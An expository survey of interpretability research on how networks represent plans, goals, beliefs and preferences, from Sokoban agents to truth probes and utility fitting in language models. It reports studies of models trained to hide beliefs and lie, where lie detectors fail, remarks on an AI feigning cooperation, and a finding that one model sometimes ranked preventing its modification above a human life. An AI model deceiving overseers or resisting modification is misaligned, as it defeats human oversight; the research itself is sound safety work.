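Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the directions probes found. Edits to the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The researchers think the probes gave some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, a milder version of the fault in the ordinary regression probe for Mess3. The agent channels score lower than the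 box channels partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew what the channels stood for, they could read part of the planning method from the weights. The network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels start a route next to each box and each target, and others extend it. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right. A mirror-image kernel extends routes backwards from a target. The kernels that let a route turn are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

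Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can take its place. If two routes for a box are active, the channels for their directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active.

The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. This is a good candidate for a standing belief-like structure because it lies in the weights and applies to every level, including levels the agent has never seen. Someone could in principle read it before running the network, but the researchers had to run the network first to learn what the channels meant.

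The researchers tested this account by breaking the mechanism and by improving it. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit to the long-term channels stopped the network from weakening a route in 85.1% of cases. The figure was only 48.9% for the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses. The researchers also found that routes fade out on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 squares a side, but multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25.

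Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

### How far a plan reveals a goal

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban studies, said he wanted to use interpretability to detect a network's goals. He had hoped planning would leave a recognisable trace, because a planner has to score several possible futures and choose the highest-scoring one. Researchers might be able to spot that step even if they couldn't tell what the futures were or how the network scored them.

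The host, Daniel Filan, objected that an agent might score its options without having any long-term goal. Someone who simply liked waving his left arm could give a high score to every action that involved waving it. Garriga-Alonso replied that a network would probably store short-term goals like that one in the form of habits. But he had also come to doubt that an AI would need explicit planning to hide its intentions. It might only need the short piece of reasoning that seeming cooperative would help it achieve its goals.

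The Sokoban agent has something like the trace he described. In the talk slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report finding "sort of a value function" and call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given position. The comparison makes some sense because targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones, both spread along routes, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation.

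The activations don't track the reward very closely, however. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer route should have a lower value. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to a target, and started the network with both routes already planned except for the last two squares of each. It chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to select whichever route connects first, with the strength of the activations deciding between routes that connect at almost the same time. Short routes usually connect first because all routes grow at about the same speed. So the agent generally behaves as if it were trying to save steps, though no activation represents a route's length as a penalty.

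Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly we read the definition, which requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. There is strong evidence for a search, since the network builds several routes, discards those that fail and chooses among the rest. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker, because nobody has found a part of the network that takes in a finished board and returns a score, as the formula in our imaginary planner does. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the kernels that start and stop routes there. These kernels and the competition between routes rank options and steer choice, so the network has a preference-like structure, but it is fair to call it only "sort of" a mesa-optimiser.

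Knowing an agent's plan may not be enough to identify its goal. If we know that a woman plans to walk to the station at noon, we can predict where she will be, but not whether she wants to catch a train or meet a friend. We would learn more by seeing whether she still goes when her friend cancels. Similarly, a single plan decoded from a Sokoban agent shows which way the boxes will go, but to infer the goal, we have to compare plans from many levels and notice that they all end with boxes on targets.

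Inferring a goal from plans has two advantages over inferring it from behaviour. Researchers see the plan before the agent carries it out, and they may see options that it considered and rejected. But plans, like behaviour, can fit more than one goal. An agent that wants boxes on targets and one that wants points would form the same plans in every ordinary level.

### Changing what an agent pursues in Craftax

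Sokoban is a poor place to try giving an agent a new goal because it offers few other goals to pursue. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to do this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for achievements. Many achievements depend on others, as when making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights.

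An agent that pursues different things at different times might keep track of its current goal in its activations, where a probe could detect it. The study trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations, because the surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Steering with the probes' directions also did not change what the agent pursued.

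*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, which goes a little further than the evidence supports. If the observations are enough to predict the next step, a probe can succeed whether or not the agent has worked out a goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether it has one. The failed steering is more informative, but steering can also fail because the probe found the wrong direction, as happened on Mess3.

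Changing the weights worked much better. The method, called sparse fine-tuning, has three steps:

1. Continue training a copy of the agent with a different reward, such as points only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most, and copy only those into the original agent.
3. Run the altered agent for 1,000 games and measure how well it does under the new reward.

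The study tested twelve rewards, including hunting various creatures, making torches, mining coal and placing stone on water. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, from the retrained agent to the original was enough to make the original score as well.

The location of these weights doesn't seem to be random. Retraining five times for the same reward in different worlds changed many of the same weights, whereas five random selections of that size would have almost none in common. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also overlapped a good deal, as we would expect if the two tasks involve similar skills. When the agent received two sets at once, it usually pursued both goals.

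This nearly meets the criterion that a goal is the smallest set of weights that can redirect a system without making it less skilled. But the original agent already hunted, mined and crafted in normal play, so the new weights may have strengthened existing reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is in view, without supplying a goal that the agent plans around. Rewards that require several steps don't rule this out. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, for example, but the agent already had reasons to make one. *Searching for Goals* favours the reflex explanation but treats the question as open.

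The contrast between the two methods suggests that what this agent pursues depends more on standing tendencies in its weights than on an activation that represents its current target. The thermostat's target is also in its weights, and a probe can't find it. The study found no shared slot into which someone could write any goal they liked. Each new goal needed its own training run, so the method shows which weights can produce a goal that researchers have already specified, but not what the original agent was pursuing.

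### A language model with a destination

Language models can receive a goal in words. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a marked square on a grid and showed it the whole grid as text before each move. The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the destination, made no significant difference. These results are good behavioural evidence that the model was trying to reach the square and that the difficulty of the route caused many of its mistakes.

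The researchers then added a key and, in some grids, a locked door that blocked the way. In every run with the door, the model collected the key and reached the destination. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs. It also moved towards the key in 75% of the cases where it strayed from a shortest path, although some of those moves would have happened by chance.

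Someone who saw only the runs with a door couldn't tell whether the model wanted the key for its own sake or only to open the door. The runs without a door separate these possibilities but still don't settle what the model wants. An observer who inferred the goal from the 17% might decide that the model likes keys, a goal that isn't in its instructions. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. It may also have wrongly believed that it needed the key. To tell a false belief from a stray preference, researchers would have to look inside the model during these runs, but the study's probes came from grids without keys.

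In those grids, the model's activations contained a blurred map. The probes found the destination reliably but tended to mark several neighbouring squares as well. Their best guess was on average less than two squares from the actual destination, even on the largest grids. The probes were worse at finding walls.

The model writes out some reasoning before it moves, and this changed what the probes could decode. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, but the next move became easier to predict. A decoder trained to output the next ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time. The reasoning may replace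 a rough picture of the whole route with a firmer choice of the next move.

The evidence for a long plan is fairly weak. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder can easily beat that because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. A decoder could also work out a likely route from the positions of the agent and the destination. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing decoders of different sizes. The largest didn't consistently do best, which makes it less likely that the decoders were solving the grids themselves. Unlike Bush and colleagues in their Sokoban work, the researchers didn't try to edit the decoded plan.

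The probes' "goal" label referred to a square on the grid, so the probes decoded a belief about where the destination was. They couldn't have shown that the model wanted to get there, because the instruction was the same in every run. A better test would keep the grid the same but tell the model to reach the marked square in some runs and avoid it in others. If a direction in the activations distinguished the two instructions, and reversing it made the model switch between reaching and avoiding the square without changing its beliefs about the grid, that would be much better evidence of a goal.

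## Looking for what a language model takes to be true

Arghal and colleagues could check their probes against the grid. For ordinary language, researchers can instead write statements they know to be true or false, run a model on them, and look for a direction in its activations that separates the two groups. That direction might be a belief-like structure or track something else that usually accompanies truth. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several methods for finding it, and others have found statements on which each method fails.

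Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest that a network trained to predict the next word might keep track of truth because this helps with prediction. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to say that this is an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" will probably be about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested a version of this idea on a one-layer transformer, using data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The network quickly memorised individual facts, then took much longer to learn to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions.

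This explains how a truth direction could arise, but a model might instead learn a feature for how reliable the writer is. Such a feature would also help with prediction if true statements appear together because careful writers produce them.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. They built most of these from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by swapping in a number from another row. They ran the statements through two models with about 7 billion weights each, OPT and LLaMA 2, and trained a probe, a small non-linear network, to predict truth from the activations at the end of each statement. They always trained the probe on five topics and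 tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT and 83% on LLaMA 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

Several comparisons suggested that the probe was detecting more than wording. The same kind of probe reached only 54% accuracy when given the sentences as represented by BERT, an older language model. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the probe reached 62.5% on its own training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it wasn't just memorising. The probability of a sentence was a poor guide to its truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored them 0.03 and 0.62.

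The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It classified at most 64% of them correctly, or 71% after the researchers raised the score a sentence needed to count as true. Before that change, it labeled about 70% of them true, perhaps because it gave high scores to anything that sounded plausible.

This kind of probe is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) applies one to multiple-choice questions, scoring each of the four answers and counting the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. This test is easier than judging statements one at a time, because a probe could pass it by detecting only which answer best fits the question.

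In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights and got similar accuracy. They then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Azaria and Mitchell's published examples had included two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both were false and the probe scored them low, so they didn't reveal any problem with negation.

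| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| With "not", no negated set in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| With "not", negated statements on the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. For the last row, the probes had also trained on the original version of every test sentence, so a probe that had found what the model takes to be true should have scored high. The score would have been about 50% if the probe had found nothing. A score of 37% means that the probe was picking up something systematic that often gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not".

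Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. She predicts the opposite of what he says, so her forecasts are accurate but don't match his beliefs. A probe trained on correct labels will likewise learn to get correct answers from whatever is in the activations, if possible.

### Searching without labels

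Another difficulty is that people can only supply labels for questions they can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No", and runs the model on both. She subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word doesn't give the game away. She then trains a linear probe that outputs a number p between 0 and 1 for each text. Training makes this quantity, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

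loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for sitting on the fence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the loss is

(0.9 − (1 − 0.1))² + 0.1² = 0 + 0.01 = 0.01

A probe that gives 0.5 to both a statement and its negation has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The probe's outputs aren't credences, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16 even if they matched the model's credences, while outputs of 1 and 0 would have a loss of 0.

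Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, about topics ranging from film reviews to common sense. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had been trained on most of the questions), their method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In the most interesting test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' answers, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Their method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that it had found something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

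But the loss has no term for truth. Alice, for example, might say yes to every question, including both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?"

| What the probe tracks | Cats: "Yes", "No" | Sum: "Yes", "No" | Loss on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| The opposite of the correct answer | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Alice's answer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
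| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss treats the first two rows alike and does not rule out the third. To choose between the first two, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle make this choice possible without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one assigned to each question by coin toss. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

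Adding more laws of probability to the loss wouldn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities that a claim is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. Coherence is a weak criterion for belief anyway, since consistent fiction meets it.

The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute most of these features, and training may tend to find truth for some other reason. Experiments are needed to show which feature the method finds in practice.

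### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They started with film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. On the plain prompts, the unsupervised probes were good at separating correct claims from incorrect ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes now perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

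Farquhar and colleagues next removed the random words and inserted a sentence saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but were poor at classifying the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's sentence, since that would also flip between the two members of each pair. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model keeps a record of what Alice thinks.

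Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion about the text being judged. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. When judging new texts, almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a researcher could not tell from the method which kind of probe it had produced.

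Two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic in that experiment. One of them takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. On the other tests it usually agreed with contrast-consistent search, although it ignores consistency. This suggests that the results come mostly from pairing the texts, and that the probes find whatever feature stands out most once the "Yes" and "No" averages are removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that removing the most prominent difference leaves the next most prominent one, which needn't be knowledge.

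Levinstein and Herrmann found an even plainer case when they used a small non-linear probe on simple statements paired with their negations. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, although half of each kind were true. Its accuracy was 55%. Subtracting each group's average removes only the average difference between the groups, so a non-linear probe can still use other differences.

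The effect also depends on the model. In T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, the probes tracked Alice's stated opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times, and her dislike of companies did not affect them. That makes the failure less inevitable than the theorem might suggest, but a researcher who used the method on questions nobody could answer would be unable to tell whether it had worked.

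### A direction that affects the model's verdicts

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to labelled statements but made them simpler and more varied. They used uncontroversial claims about which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, along with negations and pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA 2 models.

To find where a model might store its judgement of whether a statement is true, researchers gave it a prompt that labelled two example statements TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one word and one layer at a time, and measured how much each copy made the model favour TRUE over FALSE.

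Activations in three places affected the model's answer. Those at the city's name presumably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the word the model is about to write. The third place was the end of the statement, at its last word and full stop. Activations there can carry information about the whole statement and still affect the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked there for a truth direction. They found directions that clearly separated true statements from false ones. By changing the activations along such a direction, they made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

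This is better evidence of belief than accuracy alone, because it shows that the model uses the direction when it labels statements. How researchers calculate the direction also matters. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, was about as accurate, but its directions had less effect on the output.

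A small example shows why. Suppose t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f, an unrelated feature, is also 1 or −1. The model has two activations, t + f and f. Subtracting the second from the first gives t exactly, so the best direction for reading truth is (1, −1). But turning a false statement into a true one raises t by 2 and leaves f alone, which moves the activations by (2, 0). The difference between the average activations for true and false statements is also (2, 0), because f cancels out. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) would change f as well. Similarly, in the steering experiments on Mess3, the better decoder was a worse indication of what the network used.

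### Why "not" breaks some probes

Marks and Tegmark also suggest that the earlier probes may have picked up on whether the things a sentence mentions are closely associated, as Paris and France are. Close association tends to go with truth in statements without "not", but with falsehood in negated ones. Suppose a probe reads both truth and association, gives association twice as much weight, and calls a statement true if the total is positive. It would then classify the statements without "not" correctly and get the negated ones wrong.

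| Statement | Truth | Association | Truth + 2 × association | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | false |

The probe gets the first two statements right and the other two wrong. If it had trained on all four, association would not have helped, and the probe would have learned to ignore it. This would explain how a probe could score well below 50% on negated statements.

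It also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw inside LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction from false to true for statements without "not" was opposite to the direction for negated statements. Later the two were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Let T be the vector for truth and A the vector for association, and suppose that they are at right angles. The direction for ordinary statements is then T + A and the direction for negated ones is T − A. The cosine of the angle between them is

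(|T|² − |A|²) / (|T|² + |A|²)

This is near −1 when association is much stronger than truth, 0 when the two are equally strong, and near 1 when truth is much stronger. The model may therefore detect which words belong together before it computes whether the sentence is true.

Probability behaves the same way as association. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to a statement about a city has a correlation of 0.85 with whether the statement is true, where 1 is a perfect match. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model also gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that separated true from false statements of both kinds couldn't simply be tracking probability. As a further check, they made a set of texts that state no facts and end in either a likely or an unlikely word.

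In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) turned this into a method that uses two directions. One separates true statements from false ones, with or without "not". The other reverses when "not" appears, as association does in the table. According to a post about the paper, a classifier based on these directions separated true from false simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complicated lies with 95% accuracy. At this point, a linear truth direction looked like a fairly general feature of language models.

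### Truth that takes working out

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi examined how well a truth direction that works for "Paris is in France" also works for statements that take more steps to check. They wrote nine sets of statements. Three sets required recalling one or two facts, and included negations. Three required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The last three were arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

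They tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights and trained a linear probe at every layer, using the activations at the final full stop. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. This is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that always scores the false statement higher. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

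| Probe trained on | Tested on | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The same with "not" | 4 to 10 | about 0 |
| One operation | Recalling facts | 25 | 0.96 |
| Counting two cities | Counting five cities | 25 | 0.57 |
| Counting five cities | Counting five cities | 25 | 0.82 |
| Two operations | Three operations | 25 | under 0.65 |

The first row shows the same negation failure most clearly. The failure disappeared in the middle layers, where a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions found there reflect a temporary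 stage in the computation.

Probes had more lasting trouble with counting. They did almost perfectly on lists of two cities, perhaps because the model only had to check that both were in the country. With a third city, even a probe trained on such lists did noticeably worse, though adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. The paper attributes the difficulty to having to keep track of intermediate results.

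This has two possible explanations. The model may have worked out whether the statement is true but recorded the answer along a different direction. That seems to be at least part of what happens with five cities, since a probe trained on those lists scores 0.82, while one trained on two cities barely beats guessing. Or the model may not have worked out the answer by the full stop, in which case there is no belief yet for the probe to detect. This is quite plausible for three operations, because the model had no chance to write out any working. Poulis and colleagues didn't check what the models answered when asked, which would have helped to tell these cases apart.

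*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a probe that can label a statement "true", "false" or "neither". A probe with only the first two labels has to apply one of them even to statements about which the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested their probe on 16 open models.

The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city and "Answer:" after it, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. With this prompt, probes trained on sums also transferred better to simple facts. A model may assess a statement differently when it has to judge whether the statement is correct than when it only reads it. The choice of probe may exaggerate the difference between the directions,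 since logistic regression can tilt towards different unrelated features under different prompts.

The longer statements in this study were also harder, so length could account for some of the decline. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and scale may matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, though they didn't test the largest. Other work suggests limits unrelated to counting. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording of statements and concluded that the representations probes rely on depend on superficial resemblance. Training a probe on more than 40 varied datasets at once has improved transfer. This is useful in practice, but it is unclear whether the probe has found one general direction or learned to combine several narrower ones.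 If it combines several, the model would fail the criterion of uniformity.

### Four things a probe might be reading

A probe that separates true statements from false ones on a set of easy facts could be tracking truth, common opinion, what the current speaker would assert, or what the model relies on, because these nearly always agree on easy facts. They can differ on a statement like "Bats are blind", which is false, though many people say it. A character in a story might assert it or deny it. A model that writes a story in which a bat finds fruit by sight relies on the statement being false, whatever its output would be if asked directly.

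To test whether a direction represents truth, researchers need statements whose truth can't be predicted from simpler features of the text, such as the word "not", close association and probability. Marks and Tegmark, and Poulis and colleagues, have run tests with such statements. For simple facts, directions in the middle and later layers of reasonably capable models pass these tests. The results on counting and arithmetic show that a direction can pass without representing truth in general.

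To rule out *common opinion*, researchers could train the probe on facts that people generally get right and then see whether it classifies popular misconceptions as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann list "commonly believed" among the properties a probe might find, but they don't test for it. Most of the statements in the studies above can't distinguish truth from common opinion, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial claims, and Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for scientific facts that are "well known to humans".

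Farquhar and colleagues came closer with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their unsupervised probes did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better with one that included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The poor result could mean that the probes followed popular opinion or that they found nothing meaningful. Scoring the probes against the popular answers too would distinguish these explanations, but the reported scores use only the correct answers.

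Changing the speaker while keeping the question the same tests whether a probe tracks *what the current speaker would assert*. The experiments with Alice did this for unsupervised probes, and many of the probes followed her opinion. Burns and colleagues' misleading prompts gave contrary evidence, since their probe stayed accurate when UnifiedQA's answers didn't. So the result varies with the model and the prompt. In a related test, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed an affirmed or negated premise before the statement they probed, and found that the premise could change the probe's verdict. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a reader who accepts a premise should update on it, but a probe whose verdicts are inconsistent with each other under such changes hasn't revealed a belief.

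Finding out *what the model relies on* requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark's edits changed whether a model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE, so the model relies on the direction for that task. A more demanding test would edit the model's verdict on "Bats are blind" and then check whether the story about the fruit changed too. If only the label changed, the direction would be more like a representation of what to say about a statement than a belief that guides other things the model does. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Poulis and colleagues tested whether the models used the directions they found.

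Another approach is to study models that say one thing and rely on another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and assert the opposite. He verified the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to other tasks. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%. According to a post about the paper, this fell to between 50% and 65% on the trained liars, where guessing would score 50%. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there.

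The probes may therefore have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to lie, rather than when its assertion conflicts with a belief. Or training may have moved the hidden belief to a part of the activations that the probes didn't read. Either way, Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

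## Looking for what a language model prefers

Researchers looking for beliefs can use statements they already know to be true or false, but they don't know in advance what a model prefers. To find out, they ask the model to choose between many pairs of options. They estimate a utility for each option from these choices, then look for activations that predict the utilities.

### Fitting utilities to choices

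Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this by treating the utility of an outcome x as a random number that varies between comparisons, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If these numbers are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the model picks x over y is

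P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is less than z. Fitting means finding the values of μ and σ² that best match the model's choices.

Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 84% of the time and a bicycle over an umbrella 69% of the time. For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the parrot's utility must be 1 higher than the bicycle's, and the bicycle's 0.5 higher than the umbrella's. The model should then pick the parrot over the umbrella with probability Φ(1.5), or about 93%. All three choices fit on one scale if it does, but not if it picks the parrot only 55% of the time.

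A model's preferences can't be placed on a single scale if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to an umbrella and the umbrella to the parrot. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and linear probes trained to predict these utilities from activations came close to matching them.

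Some of the utilities imply disturbing trade-offs, such as GPT-4o exchanging about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have acquired value systems. The good fit shows that the models' choices are orderly, but a model could produce orderly choices by predicting what people would say about each pair. A fitted utility may also reflect both what the model believes an outcome's consequences would be and how much it wants them.

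### How stable the choices are

The choices stay consistent under superficial changes to the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated the question into seven languages, rephrased it and put unrelated text in front of it, and the utilities remained coherent. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the model's task. Five models compared 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

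The overall ranking was similar across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and trade-offs were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme contexts, and typically by a factor of 1.55 between any two. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

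These shifts could mean that a model's preferences change with context, or only that its guesses about what the user would like to read change. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open, but either way, it is risky to assume that utilities measured in one setting hold in another.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model's inconsistent choices come from several rankings rather than from noise around one. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

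- parrot, bicycle, umbrella
- bicycle, umbrella, parrot
- umbrella, parrot, bicycle

Each ranking is coherent, but overall the model picks the parrot over the bicycle two thirds of the time, and it picks the bicycle over the umbrella and the umbrella over the parrot just as often. With equal variances, the single scale that fits these choices best would give all three the same utility, making the model look indifferent.

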